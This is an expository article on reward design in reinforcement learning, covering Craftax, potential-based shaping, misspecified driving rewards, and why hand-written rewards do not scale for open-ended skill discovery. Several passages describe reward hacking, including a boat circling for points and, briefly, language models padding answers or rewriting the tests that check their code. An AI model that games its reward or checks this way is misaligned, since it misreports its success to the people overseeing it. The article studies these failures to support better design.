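# Automating reward design for open-ended skill discovery in reinforcement learning, and why hand-written rewards fail at scale

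## Rewards, skills and open-ended learning: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot's workspace, and after each action it receives a number, the reward. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this number, usually a short piece of code that a person has traditionally written. Reward design means writing that rule so that an agent trained on it does what the person wanted.

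In recent years researchers have used foundation models (large pretrained language or vision-language models) for much of this work, because they can write reward code and revise it based on how a trained agent behaves. In open-ended skill discovery, a more ambitious line of research, the agent also has no preset list of tasks and keeps acquiring new skills. Each skill still needs a reward function, and a person cannot write one for a skill that nobody has thought of yet.

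Learning from reward is attractive because it requires little of the designer. Roy (2024) notes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the designer has to know how to rate solutions, but not how to solve the problem. However, the designer controls behaviour only indirectly, through a number, and the agent may raise that number in ways the designer did not anticipate.

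### Learning from reward in Craftax

Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built the crafting game Craftax as a fast test bed for reinforcement learning. It has two versions. The smaller one, Craftax-Classic, closely copies an earlier game, Crafter, which works like a flat, simplified Minecraft. The player wanders a randomly generated 64-by-64 grid, has to eat, drink and sleep, fights zombies and skeletons, and gathers materials for better tools. Wood makes a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, the wooden pickaxe mines stone, a stone pickaxe mines iron, and an iron pickaxe mines diamonds.

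The *state* is everything true of the game at one moment: the map, the creatures, and the player's position, health and inventory. The agent sees only a seven-by-nine window of squares, plus its inventory and vital signs. At each step it picks one of 17 *actions*, such as moving left, sleeping or making a stone pickaxe, and the game moves to a new state. The agent's rule for picking is its *policy*, which assigns a probability to each action given what the agent sees. An *episode* is one play of the game, from the start until the player dies or time runs out.

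Matthews and colleagues wrote down 22 achievements for Craftax-Classic, from collecting wood to collecting a diamond. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each achievement in an episode, so collecting more wood earns no further reward. It also loses 0.1 for every point of damage and gains 0.1 for every point of health it recovers.

Training does not maximise the reward at any one step. It maximises the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, in which later rewards usually count for less:

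return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. By Roy's rule of thumb, the agent effectively looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Matthews and colleagues trained their standard agents with γ = 0.99, which gives about 100 steps. A point 100 steps away is worth 0.37 of a point now, and a point 500 steps away is worth less than 0.01. This limits the agent in a game where getting a diamond takes a long chain of preparation.

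Suppose the designer wants only diamonds. The obvious reward is one point for a diamond and zero for everything else. This reward matches the goal exactly, but it is *sparse*, meaning that it is almost always zero. Bornemann, Amadori and Cully (2026), who introduce the skill-discovery method *CODE-SHARP*, count up to nine tasks that the agent has to complete in sequence before it can mine a diamond. If an untrained agent had a one-in-ten chance of completing each task by luck (an invented figure, and probably a generous one), it would complete all nine in about one episode in a billion. Until it does, every episode scores zero and training has no rewarded behaviour to strengthen.

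A *dense* reward gives the agent reward along the way to a goal, and adding reward for intermediate progress is known as shaping. If the goal is to collect diamonds, rewarding the other achievements is a form of shaping. With the full list of achievements as reward, a standard training algorithm reached about 90% of the maximum score on Craftax-Classic in a billion steps, although it collected diamonds only some of the time and almost never grew and ate a plant.

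*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated reward-writing methods, describes a tradeoff between yes-or-no completion signals and shaped rewards. A completion signal matches the goal but may be too rare to learn from, while a shaped reward is easier to learn from but can lead the agent towards a different goal. At worst, the result is reward hacking, where the agent scores highly on the written reward without doing what its designer intended.

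The larger version of Craftax has the same problem in a mild form. It adds eight floors below the surface, with dungeons, spells and a final boss, and brings the number of actions to 43 and the achievements to 67. (The paper's text gives 65, but its list has 67 entries, and their values add up to the stated maximum of 226.) Matthews and colleagues at first gave one point for each achievement, as before. Agents usually died quickly when they went down into the dungeon, so they learned to stay out. The designers then sorted the achievements into four grades of difficulty worth 1, 3, 5 and 8 points. They still wanted the same behaviour from the agent, but the first set of rewards had not produced it.

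### Reward and fitness

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made precise the distinction between what the agent maximises and what the designer cares about. They used *reward* for the signal that drives learning and *fitness* for the measure by which an outside judge scores the agent's whole history. Their experiments show that setting the reward equal to the fitness can be a poor choice, even when the fitness is simple and fully known.

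In one of them, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieves its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues trained agents with 3,240 different reward functions, each of which gave a value to each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and compared the agents' fitness.

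Many of the rewards beat every reward based on fitness alone. The simplest fitness-based reward, which was positive when the agent was not hungry and zero otherwise, did very badly. The best reward overall penalised the agent by 0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but by only 0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty, so thirst added 0.04 to a hungry agent's penalty even though it is not part of the fitness measure. The size of this added penalty mattered a good deal, because some rewards penalised thirst so heavily that agents did not eat often enough.

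Rewarding something the designer does not care about seems to help mostly because the agent has limited time to learn. Given unlimited experience, the learning rule in these experiments would find the best policy for whatever reward it received. In 75,000 steps, it gets further if the reward also indicates that water matters. The best reward therefore depends on the learner as well as the goal, and a reward that suits one training algorithm may be wrong for another.

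### The reward design problem

This way of thinking gives a compact statement of what a reward designer is trying to do. In the notation that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses, slightly simplified, the task is to find

R* = argmax over R of E[F(A(R))]

In this expression, R is a candidate reward function, and A is the training procedure, so A(R) is the policy produced by training on R. F is the fitness function, which scores that policy, for instance by the share of episodes in which it gets a diamond. E is the average score, needed because training involves chance and two runs on the same reward can end differently. The designer wants the R with the highest average score.

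R enters the formula only through A, so evaluating a reward function requires training a policy with it and scoring that policy. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known system in which a language model writes rewards, builds this into its definition, under which the designer can access F only by submitting policies and getting scores back. Each score requires a training run, and the score alone does not show which part of the reward to change.

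The formula also assumes that F already exists. That was reasonable in Eureka's tests because the robot benchmarks came with scoring functions, which for the two-handed manipulation tasks were yes-or-no checks of success. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that the fitness function guiding Eureka's revisions implicitly depends on something that existed before the search began. Other methods have no access to a benchmark score and use a vision-language model to judge images of the agent instead. These methods are still given a sentence describing what the robot should do, so F exists even though they have no access to it.

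If an agent in Craftax is given no task except to become more capable, nothing defines success. F is then undefined, so there is no way to rank two trained policies or to find the reward with the highest average fitness. Letting the search choose F along with R does not solve this, because the easiest way to get a perfect score is to choose an F that every policy satisfies, such as being alive on the first step. A method that sets its own tasks therefore needs a standard from outside the formula for which tasks are worth setting. It must also solve a new reward design problem for each task.

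### Skills and the archive that holds them

The unit in this kind of work is the *skill*, a behaviour that the agent can be told to perform and that has its own test of success. This test, called the *success condition*, is a yes-or-no check on the environment's state. For crafting a stone pickaxe, Bornemann and colleagues check that the player's inventory holds at least one stone pickaxe. Their conditions can also read the previous state, so they can test for events, such as an increase in the wood count. A success condition is in effect a small F for one skill, and averaging it over many attempts gives a success rate.

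An agent trained on one fixed sum of rewards cannot be asked to perform a particular skill. In the larger Craftax, Matthews and colleagues found that agents became less successful at defeating zombies as training went on, and the highest-scoring agent declined the most. Zombies live only on the surface, while the dungeon offers more reward. A *goal-conditioned policy* avoids this by taking the requested skill as an extra input. The same network receives a request such as "defeat a zombie" or "collect a sapling" along with its observation of the game, and during training it earns reward for performing that skill.

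The *skill archive* is the set of skills that a discovery method has accepted so far. The method proposes a new skill, accepts or rejects it, trains the agent on the enlarged archive, and repeats the process.

### What makes discovery open-ended

An archive of skills can grow without any real discovery, for example by adding "collect one wood", "collect two wood", "collect three wood" and so on for as long as the inventory allows. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition that rules such cases out. A system is open-ended to an observer if the things it produces are both *novel* and *learnable* to that observer.

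Both words have exact meanings. The system produces a sequence of artifacts, which here could be the skills in the archive, and ℓ(t, T) is the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t.

- Novelty: for every t and every later artifact T, there is a still later artifact T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. To an observer who stopped learning at t, something more surprising is always on its way.
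- Learnability: for every artifact T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

Their television example shows why open-endedness requires both novelty and learnability. A screen of random static is learnable, since the observer gradually works out the distribution of the noise, but after that it offers nothing new. If someone keeps switching to unrelated channels, each switch may be a surprise, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next. Craftax can offer both novelty and learnability. A person who has watched an agent learn to make wooden and then stone tools will find iron tools easier to anticipate, but may still not expect fire spells.

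Because open-endedness depends on an observer, one could object that it is a matter of taste. Hughes and colleagues answer that it becomes measurable once the observer is fixed, since one can test how well that observer predicts. This is fair, but it mostly shifts the difficulty to the choice of ℓ. A person or a model still has to choose which features the observer predicts, and that choice determines what counts as interesting.

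The definition also allows for systems that are open-ended only up to a time horizon. Hughes and colleagues classify AdA, an agent trained on a vast family of simulated 3D games, this way because novelty levelled off after about a month of training. Craftax presumably runs out of novelty too, since it has nine floors and a fixed set of rules. The definition doesn't guarantee coverage either. Go programs that learned by playing themselves produced a long series of novel and learnable strategies, but reimplementations of one of them still lost to tricks simple enough for amateurs to copy. An archive of skills could likewise keep surprising its observer for a long time and still miss something obvious.

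In this definition, the observer learns by getting better at prediction. Discovery methods usually check whether the *agent* can learn the skill, which is easier to measure. Here, a *learnability test* is a trial training run that accepts a proposed skill only if the agent's success rate on it rises. A skill can pass this test even if no observer would find it novel, so a method needs a separate check for novelty.

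### Three jobs under one name

"Reward design" can mean any of three jobs, and papers often use the phrase for different ones. One example task is placing a torch in Craftax.

Choosing what to learn means deciding, for example, that placing torches is a skill worth having. Novelty and learnability are standards for making that choice. Writing the test of success means expressing the skill as a condition on the state, perhaps that a torch now stands on a square where there was none a step ago. Making the test learnable means helping an agent that has never held a torch pass often enough to improve, whether by rewarding it for collecting the wood and coal it needs first, by weighting the rewards, or by having it practise the earlier steps separately.

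Matthews and colleagues did all of this by hand for 67 achievements. Ma and colleagues took the task and its test from the benchmark and automated the job of making the test learnable. A method for open-ended skill discovery has to supply the task, write its test and make the test learnable for every skill it adds. It also loses a safeguard. When a person has supplied F, researchers can detect a badly shaped reward because the trained policy scores poorly on F. A method that writes its own success condition has no other F to check against, so an agent that passes a faulty condition is indistinguishable from one that has learned the skill.

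## Writing a reward by hand for one task, and how it goes wrong

A designer who has chosen the task can at least watch a trained agent and see whether it does the task. Most hand-written rewards come from repeated adjustments based on this check. For example, an agent in a small grid world might have to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal behind it. The designer starts with a success test that gives 1 when the agent reaches the goal. An untrained agent almost never gets there, so the designer adds shaping terms, such as rewards for holding the key and for getting closer to the door. Each term needs a weight, and the reward is usually the weighted sum. The designer then trains an agent, watches it, changes a weight or a term, and repeats this until the behaviour looks right.

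*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* records a joking name for this trial-and-error loop, "graduate student descent". Two small studies suggest that nearly everyone works this way. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely, mostly by writing to the researchers. Eight groups described how they had arrived at their reward, and all eight had tuned it by trial and error.

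Few people had looked at the consequences before these two papers, perhaps partly because many researchers never have to write a reward. As Roy points out, most research is evaluated on benchmarks that come with one.

### Driving rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

Knox and colleagues looked for ways to find faults in a reward without training anything on it. In one check, they compared the total reward for two drives that everybody would rank the same way. The car either drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination or stays parked. They could calculate both totals for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of them the crash scored higher, presumably because the reward for half a trip's progress outweighed the collision penalty.

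Another check measures how much risk a reward tolerates. It adds a third drive, a successful trip, and finds the share of successful trips, p, at which driving and staying parked score the same:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Here G is the total reward for a drive. Suppose staying parked scores 0, a successful trip 10 and a crash −40. Then p is 0.8, so driving scores better than staying parked even for a car that crashes on nearly one trip in five. Knox and colleagues converted each paper's p into kilometres per collision. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would score better than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they roughly estimated a drunk American aged 16 or 17 would.

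This is a little unfair to some of the papers. One reward came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, and the totals leave out the discounting that nearly all the papers used in training. Mild crash penalties also have a practical purpose, because an agent that still drives badly may learn not to move at all if the penalty is large. Knox and colleagues accept this, but suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

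More broadly, they complain that designers use one formula both to define good driving and to help the agent learn it. At least 13 of the 19 papers added shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. They studied eight of these 13 papers closely, and none explicitly separated the shaping from the true objective.

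The researchers had nevertheless kept tuning until their agents drove acceptably. Trial and error probably catches the disastrous faults, because the designer sees them, but it misses faults that only a different agent, or the same agent after more training, would run into.

### Rewards that fit only one learner

Booth and colleagues tested how much a reward's success depends on the learner. They used a version of Singh and colleagues' hunger-and-thirst grid, where fitness was again the number of steps the agent spent without hunger and each reward consisted of four numbers. They removed combinations that obviously rewarded the wrong thing, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each state. Then they changed one setting, repeated the training, and compared the two rankings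 of the rewards.

The rankings were almost unrelated. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates. Some of this is probably noise, since ten runs are too few to distinguish thousands of rewards with similar results. But the extreme cases persisted over 1,000 further runs. One reward gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it with a discount factor of 0.99 were not hungry for at most about 20,000 training steps on average, compared with at least 87,000 with a discount factor of 0.8.

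Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Across 107 rewards, the agreement between pairs of the four algorithms' rankings ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. For two of the algorithms, the best reward was the task score with no shaping.

Those 107 rewards came from a second study, in which 30 people had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Most were doctoral students, and all had some background in reinforcement learning. Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it was also the best policy for the task. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed this check when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. Even on a grid of at most 36 squares, 53% of the participants had therefore written a reward that did not encode the task.

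Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of participants overfitted their reward to a learner. That is 15 of the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. Participants counted as overfitting if one of their earlier rewards did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a loose definition, because the final reward may still have been the best one for the algorithm the participant was using, and the evidence from the 5,196 rewards is stronger.

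None of the participants needed reward shaping, since every available algorithm could learn from the plain task score, but 97% of them added it anyway.

### A key worth more than the goal

Most participants (83%) picked their four numbers by judging how good each state was. One of them decided that drinking mattered more than eating, and gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy for that reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. Rewards add up, so a modest reward that the agent can collect at every step may be worth more than a large one it can collect once. Only 30% of participants mentioned this. One of these explained that this kind of reward would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a reward that had the same fault when the food was far away.

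The key and the door show how large the effect is. Suppose the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and 0.2 for every step on which it carries the key. The discount factor is 0.99. Carrying the key forever is worth

0.2 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20

An agent that carries the key for n steps and then reaches the goal gets 20 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) + 0.99ⁿ, which is 20 − 19 × 0.99ⁿ. This total increases with n but never reaches 20, so the best policy never opens the door.

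The obvious repair is a smaller weight, but how small depends on how far-sighted the learner is. Carrying the key forever beats reaching the goal whenever the weight divided by (1 − γ) is more than 1, so the weight has to be below 0.01 with γ = 0.99 and below 0.001 with γ = 0.999. With γ = 0.5, the original 0.2 is fine, since carrying the key forever is then worth only 0.4.

Another repair is to reward the agent only when it picks up the key. But if it can drop the key, it can pick it up again every second step, which is worth about 10. Real projects have run into this kind of loop. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Lecture slides from Brown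 University (2024) describe a robot footballer that got extra reward for getting the ball. It stayed by the ball, touching it over and over, and never tried to score.

### Shaping that an agent cannot farm

Ng, Harada and Russell found a general cure for these loops in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for states that are closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

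F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains by moving to a better state and loses by moving back. To see why it can't farm this, add up the extra reward over an episode, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel, as does every other potential in the middle of the sum. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term shrinks to zero if the episode never ends, and it is zero if the episode ends at the goal, because the designer sets the potential there to zero. Either way the total is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent started, so the extra reward is the same for every policy and can't change which one is best.

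In the key example, let Φ be 0.2 when the agent has the key and 0 when it does not. Picking up the key earns 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198. The agent then loses 0.002 on each further step with the key, and if it carries the key forever, these losses add up to 0.198 after discounting. If it instead drops the key one step after picking it up, it loses 0.2, or 0.198 after discounting. Both tricks now earn a total of zero, so only the reward of 1 for reaching the goal affects which behavior is best. The agent still gets a signal as soon as it picks up the key, long before it first reaches the goal.

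Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any shaping reward without this form changes the best policy in some environment. A designer who knows the environment well might be able to use another form without changing the best policy, but has no general guarantee.

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy for the underlying reward, so if that reward is wrong, the shaped reward is wrong in the same way. For example, a driving reward that ranks a crash above staying parked will keep that fault whatever potential the designer adds.

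It also gives no estimate of how much faster the agent will learn. Klassen explains that the ideal potential is the total reward that the best policy would collect from each state. A designer who knew that would hardly need to train an agent, so in practice the designer has to estimate it. In the 1999 grid-world experiments, the potential came from an estimate of the number of steps left to the goal, or from the number of flags the agent had already collected in order. It is much harder to estimate how close a robot hand is to spinning a pen.

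Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for some common algorithms, this kind of shaping is equivalent to changing the learner's initial estimates of how good each action is. A poorly chosen potential therefore gives the learner a poor start. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that it sped up learning only marginally. But results were much less sensitive to the weights on the potential-based terms, which may be more useful than the gain in speed to anyone who tunes weights by hand.

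### What counts as reward hacking

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI described the most famous case in 2016, an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used these points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It scored about 20% more than human players on average but never finished the race. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues note that points and winning can be correlated in the situations a designer has in mind but not in others.

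DeepMind's (2020) overview of the problem includes a second case, in which an agent had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Part of its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. DeepMind blames the task specification rather than the learning algorithm, which worked as intended. For the same reason, Knox and colleagues dislike the term "reward hacking", which seems to imply that the agent cheated.

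Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. Call the written reward the proxy and the intended one the true reward, and let J(π) be the expected return of policy π. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy and a true reward are hackable if the agent can switch from one policy to another and gain on the proxy while losing on the true reward. The pair is *unhackable* if no such switch exists. In the example with the key, switching from opening the door to carrying the key forever is such a switch, so the pair is hackable.

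Their main result is that almost no proxy is unhackable. If the agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

A policy's return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the reward for each pair times how often the policy visits it, with later visits counting for less. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of visit frequencies, and moving in that direction raises the return. If two reward functions point in even slightly different directions, some small change in behaviour raises the return under one and lowers it under the other.

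This argument only works if the agent can make any small change in its behaviour. If it has only a finite number of policies to choose from, for example because it never randomises, Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable pairs always exist. The definition is also very strict, because it counts a disagreement of any size, even one about which of two terrible policies is better when no training run would produce either. So the theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every policy, but it doesn't show that a particular reward will go wrong in practice.

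A later definition, from a 2025 paper by Laidlaw and colleagues, is closer to what designers worry about. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses this definition. It requires the proxy and the true reward to be correlated, with coefficient r, over the situations met by a reference policy, which is some existing way of behaving. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy.

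Liu and colleagues train the agent against the worst true reward that fits this correlation. In effect, the agent maximises r times the proxy reward, minus √(1 − r²) times a penalty for behaving unlike the reference policy. Their method beat the earlier one on worst-case reward in tests on five environments. The guarantee does not hold where the agent does things the reference policy never does, which seriously limits the method if the aim is new behaviour.

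### Better agents, worse results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens to a faulty reward as the agent improves. They sorted the faults into three kinds:

- *Misweighting*: the proxy measures the right things but gives them the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes.
- *Ontological* errors: the proxy measures the goal by a different quantity, such as cars' average speed in place of people's average commuting time.
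- *Scope* errors: the proxy measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time, such as traffic speed only near a junction.

By this scheme the driving rewards that favour crashes are misweighted, and the boat race is an ontological error.

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification: Mapping and Mitigating Misaligned Models" (Pan et al., 2022) tests nine faulty rewards on four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to an epidemic, managing blood glucose, and playing an Atari game. The experiments varied the agents' capability through network size, training length, the precision of the available actions, and noise in the observations. With five of the nine rewards, more capable agents scored higher on the faulty reward but lower on the true reward, which measures what the designer wanted. In some cases, the true reward fell suddenly as capability increased. When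 the faulty reward was average speed, small networks learned to merge cars smoothly onto a motorway. Networks above a certain size held cars back on the slip road, which kept motorway traffic fast but made the average commute much longer.

This makes trial and error less reliable, because a designer who approves a reward after watching a weak agent has learned little about what a stronger one will do with it. However, four of the nine faulty rewards did no such damage.

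These networks were tiny by current standards, and the experiments are best read as an early warning. Since then, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* has shown that hand-written rewards in a standard humanoid benchmark can also be hacked. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the same problem in language models, where it ranges from padding answers because evaluators favour long ones to rewriting the tests meant to check the model's code.

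### Treating the written reward as evidence

Because designers often write the wrong reward, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that the agent should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, rather than take it literally. They call the problem of inferring what the designer wanted from the written reward *inverse reward design*.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that has to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. The designer tests the reward on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets, but the robot is later deployed where there is lava. The written reward does not penalise lava, so a robot that follows it literally drives straight through. On the test maps, the robot would have behaved the same whether the penalty for lava was large, small or zero. The written reward is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot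 should treat the right penalty as uncertain.

The method turns this into a probability. Write w̃ for the weights in the written reward and w* for the weights the designer really had in mind. The assumption is that

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × the average true reward that w̃ produces in the test environment)

Designers tend to write rewards that work well where they tested them, and β measures how reliably they do this. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward w* given the reward w̃ that the designer wrote. The robot samples likely candidates for w* and picks the route with the highest worst-case reward across them.

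In simulated grid worlds, this robot mostly avoided lava, while a robot that took the reward literally often entered it. The method also helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. The results were worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as a target.

The experimenters drew the rewards for these tests at random or fixed them in advance, rather than having someone write them. The method also needs a good description of the test environment, has to solve a planning problem many times, and assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can observe. Planning for the worst case makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, whether it is lava or a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would eventually have to ask the designer questions.

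The later study by Booth and colleagues supports the main idea, since far more of their participants' rewards worked in the easy layout than in the hard one. But it also casts some doubt on the formula, which treats designers' mistakes as random. Most participants made the same mistake, forgetting that rewards add up. Five of the 30 rewards failed even in the easy layout, and an agent that trusted them there would have drawn the wrong conclusions.

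Follow-up work tried to get better evidence from the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has people write a separate reward for each environment and infers one common goal from those rewards, so nobody has to find a single formula that works everywhere. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) looks for environments where the current reward is likely to fail and shows them to the designer, who revises the reward. In its main study, 14 robotics experts wrote driving rewards over four such rounds.

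Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested a simpler aid. They asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights in a reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad between two flags. All of them could see how their weights scored pairs of video clips that an expert had ranked. Six also got a number for how well their reward's ranking agreed with the expert's, from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Agents trained on these six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

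With groups this small, one person can change the average a lot. Four complete failures and one complete success, for example, would give the 20% figure. The amount of work involved is clearer. Participants changed their weights about 50 times on average without the score and 44 times with it, for a single landing task whose eight reward terms someone else had already chosen.

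## Why hand-writing fails when the skills are not known in advance

The people who tuned the Lunar Lander reward knew the task from the start, but in open-ended skill discovery nobody has a full list of the tasks in advance. In the first version of the CODE-SHARP paper (February 2026), Bornemann and colleagues argue that hand-designed rewards are infeasible in this setting because a designer would need either extensive knowledge of the possible skills or the foresight to avoid pitfalls such as reward hacking.

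This short argument contains four claims, and some are much stronger than others:

- A designer cannot reward a skill that nobody has thought of.
- The work grows with every skill.
- Each reward needs its own search for loopholes.
- An error in an early skill affects the skills built on it.

### Skills that nobody has thought of

A person who writes a reward for a skill must already have that skill in mind, so hand-written rewards almost by definition can't target unknown skills. This matters only if the missing skills are worth having. One example from CODE-SHARP's long runs on the larger Craftax suggests that some are. The mines in that game are dark, and the method's language model proposed the skill of walking to the edge of a lit area, then a skill that builds on it by placing a torch there. Each torch extends the lit area, so an agent that alternates between the two skills explores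 the mine.

Few people would list "stand at the edge of the light" as a goal, because it achieves nothing by itself. But a designer who had watched an agent wander in the dark might have thought of it, and it is a single example chosen by the method's developers.

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence that a list written beforehand will put skills in the wrong order. In this Minecraft system, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 chooses the agent's next task based on its inventory, surroundings, and past successes and failures. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's choices with random ones, the agent discovered 93% fewer kinds of item. A curriculum that people had designed in advance also did worse than GPT-4's. Wang and colleagues point out that such a curriculum ignores the agent's current situation. An agent that starts in a desert, for example, should learn to collect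 sand and cactus before it looks for iron.

A designer could also watch the agent and add skills during training. The limit is then the designer's time.

### Work that grows with every skill

How much work each skill adds depends on what the designer has to write. A success condition may take only a line of code, and similar conditions can share a template. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes 1,581 Minecraft tasks with automatic yes-or-no tests. These tasks come from templates for surviving, harvesting, making tools and fighting, with variations in details such as quantity, terrain and starting inventory. CODE-SHARP's long runs found about 90 skills each, and writing 90 such tests by hand would be a modest job.

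Dense rewards take much more work to write, so Fan and colleagues wrote them for only a small share of their tasks. The table gives success rates on eight tasks for agents trained on the yes-or-no test alone, on a hand-written dense reward, or on the test plus a reward model learned from videos.

| Task | Test only | Hand-written dense reward | Test plus reward learned from video |
|---|---|---|---|
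| Milk a cow | 0.0% | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Hunt a cow | 0.3% | 48.3% | 83.5% |
| Shear a sheep | 0.0% | 52.3% | 12.1% |
| Hunt a sheep | 0.3% | 41.9% | 8.1% |
| Fight a spider | 47.8% | 87.5% | 80.5% |
| Fight a zombie | 8.8% | 49.8% | 47.3% |
| Fight a pigman | 0.0% | 13.6% | 1.6% |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Each figure averages only three training runs, which often differed widely. Even so, agents given only the success test almost never succeeded on six of the eight tasks. Success tests are easy to write, but agents often can't learn from them alone.

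If each of 90 dense rewards took as many revisions as the weights in the Lunar Lander study, a designer would make between 4,000 and 4,500 revisions. This estimate is probably too high, since the designer would reuse terms from one skill to the next.

Some goals have no simple test. Fan and colleagues wrote 216 "creative" tasks by hand, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside, and decided that writing them this way would not scale. They got another 1,344 from YouTube tutorials and the language model GPT-3. They then had many more task descriptions, but still no code that could check whether an agent had built a haunted house.

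### A separate search for loopholes

Potential-based shaping rules out one family of loopholes for any number of skills, provided each success condition is right, but the conditions still need to be checked individually. For example, a test for surviving three days in Minecraft might pass an agent that seals itself in a hole and waits. No general-purpose check can determine whether this is a fault, because that depends on what the designer wanted the agent to learn.

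Companies that train language models have the same problem on a commercial scale. The research organisation Epoch AI interviewed people about the reinforcement learning environments and tasks these companies use. Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as a key sign of quality, and preventing reward hacking takes extensive rework of both environments and tasks. Adding tasks without losing quality is also hard, mainly because someone has to coordinate a growing number of task builders and maintain quality checks.

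Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each of 90 rewards independently has a 10% chance of a fault that the designer misses. Then

expected number of faulty rewards = 90 × 0.1 = 9

chance of no faulty rewards = 0.9⁹⁰ ≈ 0.000076, or about 1 in 13,000

For an even chance of no faults at all, the designer would have to get the fault rate down to about 0.8% per reward.

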